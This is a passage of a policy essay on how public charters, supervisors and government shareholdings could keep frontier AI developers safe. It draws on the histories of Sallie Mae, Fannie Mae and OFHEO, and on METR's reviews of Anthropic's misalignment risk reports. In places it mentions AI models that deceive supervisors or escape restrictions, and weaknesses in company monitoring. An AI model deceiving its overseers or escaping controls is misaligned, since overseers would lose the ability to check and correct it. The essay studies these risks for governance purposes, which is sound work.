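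*Leading Lady* (Dillon, 2007) recounts how the bargain broke down in 1993. The Clinton administration expanded a programme of direct government loans to students, which threatened to make Sallie Mae unnecessary. A new federal fee also cancelled most of the company's borrowing advantage. The charter still restricted Sallie Mae but now gave it little in return, so the company asked to leave. A chartered company has little reason to accept the state's control once the state withdraws most of the charter's benefits.

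In 1996 Congress allowed a new holding company to own both Sallie Mae's chartered body and an unrestricted business. The chartered body had until 2008 to wind up its affairs but finished on December 29, 2004 (Lea 2006, *Privatizing a Government Sponsored Enterprise*), after refinancing more than $100 billion of assets. According to the Reason Foundation's *Sallie Mae Concludes Privatization*, the company put enough cash and Treasury securities into a trust to pay off the last $1.85 billion of its chartered bonds. The U.S. Treasury applauded the result in *Treasury Announces Successful Privatization of Sallie Mae*, and it was a success for bondholders and taxpayers.

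Federal Financial Analytics, a firm that had advised some of Sallie Mae's competitors, objects that Sallie Mae was free of its old limits during the transition while it still had its cheap funding. Stanton, in *Reducing government involvement in a market*, argues that the scale and low costs Sallie Mae gained under the charter explain its later dominance. Sallie Mae bought rival lenders and debt collectors, and its share of new federal student loans rose from 15% in 1999 to 27% in 2006, while the government's direct programme fell from 32% to 23%. According to Dillon, Sallie Mae's shares had risen by 1,900% since 1995.

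Congress voted for this, so it was not drift, but it still ended the public purpose, and the company kept what the charter had helped it build. An AI developer that left a charter in this way would keep the models it had trained with public chips or electricity. The state could charge for that advantage. It should also keep the safety duty in force for those models, because they would be no less dangerous after the charter ended.

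### What the three have in common

Each company's public purpose was too vague to settle a dispute. The law behind the Home Loan Banks states no mission, and Layton finds no government-sponsored enterprise whose mission is specific enough to stop it from using its subsidies for profit. This vagueness began to matter when the companies' original businesses came under threat and managers looked for income elsewhere. USEC sold its uranium stocks as prices fell, the Home Loan Banks lent for general purposes after the savings institutions collapsed, and Sallie Mae moved into almost every part of student lending when it faced competition from the government's direct loans to students.

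Executive pay can also draw a chartered body away from its mission. A manager whose pay depends on the size of the balance sheet has a reason to lend whether or not the loans serve that mission. Fannie Mae paid its executives partly in share options, and its chief executive received $17.1 million in 2003. The board justified the sum by comparing the company with financial institutions of similar size, mostly global banks with far more staff and products. Pay probably does not have to be tied to shares to have this effect. The Home Loan Banks have no traded shares, yet they also compared themselves with commercial banks of equal size, and most of their chief executives earn $2 million or more.

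USEC drifted after it was privatised, and the Home Loan Banks have never left their charter, so leaving the charter is not always the last step. Three cases are also too few to show how often chartered companies drift, particularly since these became well known because of their troubles.

### Why the Federal Reserve Banks are different

Congress modelled the Home Loan Banks on the 12 regional Federal Reserve Banks, and private banks own shares in both. Yet Layton judges that the Reserve Banks never lost the balance between mission and profit. He credits the Federal Reserve Board in Washington, a government body with enough authority over the Reserve Banks to prevent them from losing it. The president of the New York Reserve Bank, which is larger and more complex than any Home Loan Bank, earns $430,000. The Reserve Banks also have no lobbying organisation, whereas the Home Loan Banks founded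 one about 25 years ago and raised their lobbying spending by 40% after their regulator announced its review.

The history of the Home Loan Banks gives this explanation some support. From 1932 to 1989, a similar board oversaw them and had the power to approve executive pay. Congress abolished the board because it had supervised savings institutions badly, and in 1999 Congress took the power over pay away from a successor. Much of the drift came afterwards. However, commercial banks also joined in 1989, so it is hard to tell which change mattered more.

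A simpler explanation, which Layton does not discuss, is that the Reserve Banks' owners would gain nothing if the Reserve Banks pursued profit. The law caps dividends on Reserve Bank shares at 6% a year, and the Reserve Banks normally pay their remaining profits to the Treasury. The Federal Reserve has taken on large new activities, such as buying mortgage securities, but not to enrich the banks that own its shares.

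A frontier AI developer could hardly raise the money it needs with a 6% limit on dividends, and OpenAI gave up its own cap on investors' profits. Outside control of executive pay would be easier to adopt. Layton proposes a board of government employees that would approve the executive pay, budgets and housing plans of the government-sponsored enterprises. An AI charter could give a similar board a veto over any bonus that depends on a launch date.

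### Drift or adaptation

The Home Loan Banks' defenders can argue that the banks adapted to a changing market. *FHLBank System at 100* acknowledges that their loans were a reliable source of cash for members in 2008 and during the pandemic. If the banks had lent only to the savings institutions of 1932, they would have been of little use by 1990. American Banker's *Critics have misread the CBO's report on the Federal Home Loan banks* adds that participants in the regulator's review wanted more from the banks, and that the banks had volunteered to raise their housing payments from 10% to 15% of income. Even USEC's plant closure made sense, because the company had too little work for two plants. An AI charter would need even more room to adapt, because its thresholds would soon go out of date.

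This is a good argument against freezing a charter, but not for letting the company decide alone. Sallie Mae's charter struck a sensible compromise by requiring the company to give the leading members of two congressional committees 30 days' notice before starting certain new kinds of programme. An AI charter could require notice for any change to a safety policy and outside consent for a change that weakens it. Useful changes would usually still go ahead despite the publicity.

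The direction of the changes also helps show why they were made. New evidence should sometimes make a safety policy stricter and sometimes looser. If ten revisions in a row make it easier to launch a model, commercial pressure is a more likely explanation than new evidence.

### Signs to track at an AI developer

The Home Loan Banks' experience suggests choosing measures of drift before it begins, when the company has less reason to dispute them. The table lists five proposed measures and, for each, an innocent explanation that a supervisor would have to rule out.

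| What to track | Change that suggests drift | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of computing power spent on safety work | It falls while the total grows | Tests have become cheaper to run |
| Published risk thresholds | A limit rises, or a required safeguard disappears | The old test measured the wrong thing |
| Time for safety tests before a launch | It shrinks as models become more capable | The company has automated some tests |
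| Launches that the safety committee delayed | Delays stop, although warnings continue | Staff fix problems earlier |
| Share of executive pay tied to revenue or the share price | It rises | The company changed pay for all staff |

Computing power is probably the most useful of these because it is scarce, expensive and easy to count, but the definition needs care. If a developer uses 10 of its 100 units of computing power for safety work, and three years later uses 20 of 1,000, it can truthfully announce that it has doubled its effort, although the share has fallen from 10% to 2%. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured "to date" to a team working on controlling superhuman AI, so the promised amount would not have grown with the company. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year later.

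The company should not decide what counts as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer in some ways, but it also improves the product, so the company would have paid for it anyway. A stricter measure would count only work that brings in no revenue, such as testing whether a model can deceive its supervisors. This measure would miss some valuable research but be harder to inflate.

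A supervisor can check for drift in safety thresholds by comparing each new version of a safety policy with the one in force when the charter began, since a series of small changes may look harmless one at a time. The supervisor should also look for clauses that tie a developer's safety requirements to what its rivals do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. This may be reasonable in a particular case, but it lets the least careful developer influence the standards of the others.

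Except for the published thresholds, most of these figures would have to come from the company. GAO's *U.S. Enrichment Corporation Privatization* (2006) found that USEC's delays in providing data had hindered the Department of Energy's oversight of an agreement to decontaminate uranium. An AI charter should set a deadline for each figure and withhold the next delivery of chips until the company provides the figures.

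## Supervisors and how companies weaken them

A supervisor can withhold chips from a developer that hides its figures only if it notices that the figures are missing or wrong. For that, it needs access to the company's records, systems and staff, and examiners who understand what they find. It also needs secure funding. It needs the power to set rules, because otherwise it can only hold a company to the company's own promises, and the power to stop a dangerous activity, because a fine after a catastrophic launch would come too late.

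A company can weaken its supervisor by refusing access, or by handing over thousands of pages and leaving out the important one. It can also hire away the supervisor's best people. Legislators can cut the budget when the supervisor makes enemies, or write the rules into a statute so that the supervisor cannot tighten them. They can also make the supervisor's power to stop a company so drastic that no official would dare to use it.

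### The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Congress created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) in 1992 to make sure the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac stayed solvent. OFHEO could examine their books whenever it wanted. The companies paid its costs, but it could collect only as much as Congress approved in each year's spending bill, a limit the main bank regulators did not face. Anyone who wanted to punish OFHEO therefore had to persuade only a few members of the committees that wrote its budget.

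Congress also fixed the minimum capital levels in the statute, so OFHEO could not raise them when the companies took more risk. Under a second, risk-based test, each company had to hold enough capital to survive ten years of heavy mortgage losses and large changes in interest rates, plus another 30% for management and operating problems. Congress wanted the detailed rule by December 1994, but OFHEO published it in September 2001 and could enforce it only a year later. OFHEO then left its formula for predicting defaults unchanged while lending standards fell. The economists Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen later blamed the test's failure on this unchanged formula and on an assumed fall in house prices that was too mild.

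Access also did not help much when the supervisor lacked enough expertise. OFHEO's published examinations regularly found that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac exceeded its standards. In January 2003, after a new outside auditor replaced Arthur Andersen, Freddie Mac announced that it would have to correct several years of accounts. The company had understated its profits by about $5 billion, largely to make its growth look steady. OFHEO fined it $125 million that December.

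OFHEO next hired accountants to go through Fannie Mae's books, and reported serious errors in September 2004. Its final report, in May 2006, described how managers had shifted expenses between years to reach the profit targets that decided their bonuses. In 1998, for example, Fannie Mae postponed about $200 million of expenses. If it had recorded them on time, its executives would have received none of these bonuses. The company agreed to pay a $400 million penalty without admitting or denying wrongdoing.

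### How the companies fought back

According to the 2006 report, Fannie Mae's managers directed lobbyists during the examination to obtain a congressional request for an investigation of OFHEO. The lobbyists also sought wording in a spending bill that would cut OFHEO's budget until it had a new director.

The director, Armando Falcon, had already nearly lost his job in February 2003. The White House moved to replace him the same day he published a report on what might happen to the financial system if one of the companies failed. Freddie Mac's scandal broke a few months later, and Falcon stayed until 2005.

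Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac spent more than $164 million on lobbying between 1999 and 2008, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. That averages about $16 million a year, more than half the 2003 budget of their regulator, OFHEO, which was roughly $30 million. In 2005 Freddie Mac secretly paid a consulting firm $2 million to campaign against a Senate bill for a stronger regulator. The bill never reached a vote of the full Senate. Daniel Mudd, then Fannie Mae's chief operating officer, wrote in a 2004 memo that the company used to be able to "write, or have written, rules that worked for us".

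The scandals gave OFHEO some bargaining power. It got both companies to hold 30% more capital than the statutory minimum and to limit their mortgage holdings. But it had tied these terms to the accounting problems. In early 2008, once both companies were publishing their accounts on time again, OFHEO lifted the limits and reduced the extra capital requirement to 20%, just as mortgage losses were rising.

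On July 30, 2008, Congress replaced OFHEO with FHFA, which also regulates the Home Loan Banks. The table lists the new agency's main powers alongside the failures they addressed.

| Weakness of OFHEO | What happened | FHFA's power |
|---|---|---|
| Congress approved its budget every year | Fannie Mae's lobbyists tried to have it cut during an examination | Sets its own charges on the companies |
| The statute fixed minimum capital | OFHEO got more only by agreement | Can raise the minimum itself |
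| No general power to limit mortgage holdings | The agreed limits ended in 2008 | Can limit holdings by regulation |
| The housing department approved new programmes | Two regulators each saw part of the business | Reviews new products as well as solvency |
| It could take over a failing company but not close it | Lenders had little reason to fear a loss | Can close a company and divide its losses |

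FHFA took control of both companies 38 days later, so most of its new powers came too late to prevent anything. On July 10, OFHEO had still called both companies adequately capitalised, and they did meet the capital levels set in the statute.

### Capture, or what Congress wanted

A regulator that serves the company it supervises is "captured". The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries tend to get the regulation they want, because a few companies with a lot at stake will lobby harder than millions of people who each lose a little.

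OFHEO doesn't fit this description well, at least after 2003. It spent years investigating Fannie Mae, which a captured regulator is unlikely to do, and Fannie Mae attacked its budget, which would have been unnecessary if OFHEO were captured. The good marks OFHEO gave earlier could be a sign of capture, but inexperience explains them about as well.

The rival explanation is that Congress wanted a weak regulator because it wanted cheap mortgages. Congress chose the low capital levels and the yearly budget votes. At a hearing in September 2003, Barney Frank, the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, said he wanted to "roll the dice a little bit more" in favour of subsidised housing. Many Republicans also liked policies that promoted home ownership.

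The two explanations are hard to separate because the companies helped shape what Congress wanted, for instance by opening offices around the country and publicising the mortgages they financed there. The second probably explains more, because Congress created a strong regulator only when it also had to authorise a rescue. An AI charter can protect examiners from capture by limiting companies' ability to hire them away, but such limits do little if legislators want the product more than the supervision. Members of Congress who fear losing an AI race with China could easily feel that way.

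Examiners who work inside a company face a more personal kind of capture. In 2009 the New York Reserve Bank asked David Beim, a finance professor, why its supervision had missed so much before the financial crisis. He found that examiners had become too deferential to the banks, and one interviewee had seen capture set in within three weeks.

### Present powers over frontier AI

OFHEO had a detailed statute but could rarely stop anything. Federal supervision of frontier AI at the end of 2026 has nearly the opposite problem. According to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the Trump administration regularly prevents releases "based on unspecified criteria". Developers cannot know in advance what would satisfy the government, and the public cannot tell whether officials blocked a model for safety reasons.

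The three state laws rely mainly on disclosure. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. California's law, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's, which takes effect in January 2027, gives them 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. OpenAI earned $1 million about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Illinois will be the first state to require yearly independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. None of the three laws requires a licence for new models, so a state would probably have to go to court to stop one.

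The federal testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. It evaluates models before release under voluntary partnerships with developers, and Congress has not established it by law. A draft bill from June 2026 would establish it, with a director appointed by the commerce secretary, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains. By contrast, OFHEO's director had a five-year term and needed the Senate's consent. The draft bill could also override the three state laws.

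The White House also has an accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. The companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026, and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). But the accord is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026). The companies will also choose their own auditors, much as Freddie Mac once chose Arthur Andersen.

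### What METR learned from withheld material

The best evidence of what access can reveal comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks. In October 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

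Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. That reason weakens as models become more capable. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

Jurkovic and colleagues read examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, and thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have judged the monitoring too favourably and had no way of knowing it. State laws that depend on published frameworks and reports are open to the same problem.

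Anthropic has since widened METR's access. On October 15 it announced that six METR staff were getting company hardware, desks and nearly the same access as its own risk team, and that it would have no veto over their published risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). But Anthropic still had a right to redact, and in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where the redactions mattered.

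METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows why someone outside the company should judge whether it has crossed its own limits. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR cannot require Anthropic to act on that opinion.

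In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued in September that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic, and had no authority that the company could not revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. The blunt October review partly answers the worry about independence, but a charter or statute would still have to give METR authority that Anthropic could not revoke.

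Secrecy would be less of a problem if the reviewer were a government supervisor. Bank examiners also keep most of what they see confidential, but they can order a bank to change its behaviour. An AI supervisor could keep trade secrets from competitors and still use them as grounds for stopping a test.

### Who judges compliance

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law, proposes mandatory evaluations and yearly audits. ARI's blueprint gives the government a much larger role.

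| Question | OpenAI | ARI |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what is safe enough? | Mainly the developer, which must explain its remaining risks | The government, through minimum standards |
| Who checks the developer? | Auditors it hires, certified assessors and CAISI | Government examiners at first, with accredited private firms possibly joining later |
| Can the government stop a launch? | CAISI can only recommend safeguards | Yes, with court review |
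| What time limit does the government face? | If CAISI misses its deadline, the developer may launch | An emergency order ends after 72 hours unless officials ask a court to extend it |
| What happens to state laws? | Federal law replaces those on the same risks | Stronger state laws remain |

OpenAI has some reason to be cautious about CAISI, since a new agency with too few experts could hold up useful models for months. It wants Congress to give CAISI staff, secure computers and classified data before the agency takes on more duties. But letting developers launch when CAISI is late gives them a reason to prefer a slow CAISI. If five developers each submitted a model in the same month and CAISI had the staff to finish only two evaluations before the deadline, the other three models could launch unexamined. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier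 AI* (2026) similarly criticizes the evaluation requirement for constraining developers only as far as CAISI's capacity allows. If Congress paid for CAISI through yearly spending bills, as it did for OFHEO, a developer could also weaken the requirement by lobbying against CAISI's budget.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) separates two questions that an audit can easily confuse, whether a developer follows its own safety framework and whether that framework is good enough. Private firms might eventually answer the first, but only the government would answer the second. The model discussed earlier escaped its restrictions in 0.2% of trials. If its developer's framework allowed 1%, an auditor who checked only compliance would have to pass it, but a government examiner could conclude that the limit was too high. The distinction matters because, as ARI notes, each of the three leading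 developers has abandoned or worked around some of its own safety commitments over the past two years.

ARI's blueprint also has sensible protections against capture. Fees for private examiners would pass through a fund run by the regulator, and no examiner could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. Examiners would rotate, and rules would restrict staff moves between examiners and developers. In the final phase, each developer would choose one examiner for each type of risk and the government would assign a second. If their findings differed markedly, a review would follow, so a lenient examiner would risk exposure. Unlike Ball's certification plan, ARI's would give developers no legal protection for passing.

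The plan depends heavily on the government's ability to hire people who understand frontier models. ARI expects the government to have the competence but not the capacity for the volume of examinations, which seems optimistic given how long OFHEO missed Freddie Mac's errors. The scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, which would force a useful review but also give the companies a fixed date by which to build opposition.

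### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. None had become law by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Both would leave testing to independent organisations.

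The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to giving a supervisor what OFHEO lacked. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release. CAISI could also require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. The New York Reserve Bank's experience suggests rotating the evaluators often and having them report to someone outside the company.

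The companies are trying to shape the legislation. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, writes that a leaked bill Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and would arguably make it harder to stop a dangerous release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, found the bill stronger than that act in some ways and weaker in others, but doubted that it was better than no bill, given how much state law it would override. He also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company could have handled the matter better, but pointed to its support for California's law when regulation was unpopular. Proposing a bill is ordinary politics and much less serious than trying to cut a regulator's budget during an investigation. Still, ARI (2026) and other groups had urged the Senate in September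 to let the government, not the companies, set the standards.

Timing may be the SAFE AI Act's biggest weakness. The commerce secretary could issue emergency halt orders almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues note that most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. OFHEO's capital rule came almost seven years after its deadline, so these measures could take even longer. Until then, the secretary could halt a model but would have few government evaluators inside the companies to advise on when to do so.

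## The state as owner, customer and regulator

Halting a model would be even harder for a government that owned part of the developer or relied on its models in war. A halt would lower the value of the government's shares or leave soldiers without a tool they used every day. These losses would be immediate, while the accident officials hoped to prevent might never have happened.

If a developer is worth $1 trillion and a two-month halt would cut its share price by 10%, a state with a 5% stake would lose $5 billion on paper, and a state with half the shares would lose $50 billion. The federal government already taxes company profits at 21%, so it has a financial interest in fast growth even without shares. But a developer that makes losses pays little tax, and a halt would affect the share price within minutes but could take years to affect tax revenue.

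State ownership could also make a company safer. Officials answer to voters, who would suffer from an accident, and in Hart and colleagues' model a state manager needs permission for cost cuts that a private owner can make freely. It is hard to tell by argument alone which effect is stronger, but pollution control offers some evidence.

### Public owners and pollution rules

In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2016) compared publicly and privately owned facilities under two US laws. For the Clean Air Act, they studied 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned 11% of the plants and 18% of the hospitals. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they studied 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013, nearly nine in ten of them public. They adjusted for size, earlier violations and enforcement, local incomes, and differences between states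 and years.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking clean-air rules | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious clean-air violations | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Drinking-water health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test water or report results | 29% more | Yes |
| A fine after a clean-air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
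| Any sanction after a clean-air violation | 1% less likely | No |
| Formal action after a water violation | 3% less likely | No |

The gaps in compliance are smaller than they look. About 11% of the power plants and hospitals were breaking clean-air rules in a typical year, so a 9% increase is only about one percentage point. When Konisky and Teodoro added every other type of facility that reports under the Clean Air Act, this gap was no longer statistically significant.

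Public utilities may be harder to regulate than private ones. A public utility needs political approval to raise its prices or buy new equipment, so its managers may find it harder to comply with the rules. The regulator may also find it harder to punish violations, because a fine takes money from the same public that the regulator serves, and it cannot easily close a town's only waterworks. Public bodies can also ask politicians to overrule the regulator. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power company, lost a series of disputes over environmental law and its Tellico Dam, and then obtained an exemption from Congress.

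Some evidence points the other way. Earnhart and Jacobson, in *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, found that some government-owned treatment facilities broke pollution limits less often than private ones. In most of their results, government-owned facilities also responded more strongly to enforcement.

The study's findings on punishment are probably more relevant to AI than those on compliance. A developer that can sell shares does not need a town council's approval to pay for safety tests, but a government could well hesitate to fine a company it partly owns. The conflict might be even sharper than in the study, where local governments owned most of the public facilities and federal or state agencies regulated them. If the federal government held a stake in an AI developer, it would be both part owner and regulator. But a 5% stake would presumably have a weaker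 effect than a town's outright ownership of its waterworks.

### Nuclear plants and market pressure

Private owners can have good financial reasons to be careful. From the late 1990s, about half of US nuclear reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to independent companies that sold electricity at market prices. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared the reactors that changed hands with those that did not, before and after the sales, and found that safety improved, although critics had feared that the new owners would cut corners.

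The sold plants had fewer fires, fewer unplanned power changes and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. Hausman suggests that the owners improved maintenance because a reactor earned large profits while it ran and nothing while it was shut. The estimates are noisy because such events are rare, and they cannot measure the risk of a catastrophe. Hausman warns that the result depends on a regulator that can close unsafe plants, and that the result may not hold for a plant that is about to close anyway.

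Lei and Tsai, in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, reworked the analysis and found a much smaller effect. The effect on unplanned emergency shutdowns was no longer significant once they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman answered their criticisms in *Comment* (2019). The cautious conclusion is that the sales did not make the plants noticeably less safe on these measures. The study also does not directly test state ownership, because most of the sellers were private companies too.

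Safe operation keeps a nuclear reactor earning money, whereas an AI developer often has to give up revenue while it finishes its tests. A regulator could bring the developer's incentives closer to the reactor owner's by halting its launches after any serious escape, so that careful testing would protect future income. But the threat works only if the developer believes it, which is less likely if the government owns shares in the company or needs its models.

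### Profit under mixed ownership

Under a charter, the state and private investors might own the company jointly. *Ownership and Performance in Competitive Environments* (Boardman and Vining, 1989) compared private, mixed and state-owned companies among the 500 largest industrial firms outside the United States. Private companies did substantially better than similar mixed or state-owned ones. Mixed companies were no more profitable than fully state-owned ones, and on some measures less so.

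Later evidence mostly supports private ownership. In *The Inferior Performance of State Owned Enterprises*, Goldeng, Grünfeld and Benito cite a survey of 52 studies. Private companies did better in 32 of them, state companies did better in five, all concerning monopoly utilities, and the other 15 found no clear difference. Their own data on Norwegian companies in the 1990s also showed lower returns and higher costs under state ownership, even after they allowed for differences in competition.

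These studies measured profit and efficiency, not safety, so a developer that delayed a profitable launch for two months of tests would also count as a poor performer. They are therefore weak evidence about whether a mixed AI company would be careful. But they are a reason to doubt that adding private shareholders to a state company, or the state as a shareholder to a private one, combines the strengths of both. Directors who face different demands from each group of owners may serve neither well, which makes it more important for the charter to specify which aim comes first.

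### Proposals for a public stake in AI

The Trump administration has made the US government a shareholder in many companies. In August 2025 it turned grants for the chipmaker Intel into a stake of about 10%. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the stake was worth about five times what the government had paid, and that the administration had announced share deals with more than two dozen companies. The government has no seat on Intel's board and generally has to vote with the board. But it can buy another 5% at a fixed price if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip factories, so even a mostly passive stake can discourage a particular decision.

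OpenAI's Sam Altman first suggested government stakes in AI companies to the administration in early 2025, according to The Next Web's *Trump wants the American public to own a piece of OpenAI*. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" to invest in AI developers and companies that use AI. The fund could pay the returns to households. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a plan for OpenAI to donate shares to such a fund. By July, Altman was suggesting that all the leading AI companies give up 5%, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026).

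In early June, President Trump spoke of a plan in which "the American public essentially becomes a partner with the companies" and might receive dividends. The same week, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time tax of 50% on the stock of the largest AI companies. They would pay it in shares to a public fund, which would use its votes to obtain board seats and block decisions it considered harmful.

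| Proposal | Income for the public | Votes | Safety powers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel stake (precedent) | Gains on about 10% of the shares | Government generally votes with the board | None | In force since August 2025 |
| OpenAI's reported 5% | Returns on donated shares | None announced | None announced | Reported in July 2026, no known agreement |
| Trump's "partnership" | Possible dividends | Unspecified | Unspecified | Discussed in June 2026, no known terms |
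| Sanders's 50% | Returns on half the stock | Yes, with board seats | A block on harmful decisions | Announced in June 2026, not law |

Only Sanders's plan would clearly give the public any power over safety, and at some companies its 50% share would carry less than half the votes. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the vote on most matters through their special class of stock. A fund with half of the other votes would have about 25% of the total, and the founders and the trust would still elect the directors. The law would have to override these share classes to give the fund control. The fund would also need its own testers to know which launches to block.

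The Next Web reports that many people consider the plan unlikely to pass, and that seizing half of a company's stock raises constitutional questions. Such a seizure would also be close to the expropriation that Bostrom wants governments to promise never to carry out. Altman's version is voluntary, which avoids that problem, but the fund would be only as large as the companies chose to make it. Anthropic has said it is not part of the discussions.

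### The case for and against public shares

If AI replaces a lot of human work, income will move from wages to the owners of AI companies, and a public stake would return some of it to the public. The amounts are modest at present. Investors valued OpenAI at more than $850 billion in June 2026, so a 5% stake was worth at least $42.5 billion, or roughly $320 for each American household. A yearly dividend would be far smaller. A 5% stake would change people's lives only if the company grew enormously, so a public that owned shares might come to want faster growth.

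Wilkins and Tucker also make a democratic argument, asking whether the public will have any meaningful say in how a few companies change work and public debate. They point out that governments in Europe and Asia commonly own shares in large companies, including Volkswagen and Renault, and criticise the administration for making its deals with little or no public debate. Their argument supports a voting stake much better than a donated stake that only pays dividends.

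The main objection, from Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, is that a government that owns shares in a developer may be less willing to impose or enforce safety rules that would lower their value. Three days before Trump described his partnership, he signed an order asking developers to voluntarily submit frontier models for government testing up to 30 days before release. Making the testing compulsory could have lowered the value of any shares the government was about to receive.

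Shares would also give lenders another reason to expect a bailout, since a collapse would cost the government money and households their dividends. Taxes could raise the same revenue without making officials shareholders in particular companies. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, is exploring a fund that would draw on taxes on productivity gains from AI. Sharing the income seems reasonable, but it does not require the state to own part of a developer, and non-voting shares would do nothing for safety.

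### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

A government that buys AI may press the developer to drop limits on its use. The Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude in military operations since 2024, according to a court order that appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In July 2025, Anthropic signed a contract with the department, worth $200 million according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic relaxed its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

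Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the court's opinion, gives the most detailed account of the dispute. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" clauses into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept one, and Anthropic refused on February 26.

The government's measures against Anthropic went beyond cancelling the company's contract. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts that Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The department relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had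 to sue in two courts.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on March 26 (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*). Her injunction stopped the government from carrying out its measures while the case continued, and the administration appealed (Metz, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*). Her final ruling, on August 27, set aside the designation under the first law. She found that the government had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it, and had no clear basis for believing the company would sabotage its model.

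The appeals court in Washington, D.C., took the opposite view of the second designation, which rests on a broader 2018 law. In April it declined to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's needs during a war. On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but held that the law covers anyone who might manipulate a product so that it stops working, whatever the motive. When Anthropic said it had no remote kill switch, the court answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department cannot keep using an old one forever.

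Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers sabotage and deception but not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

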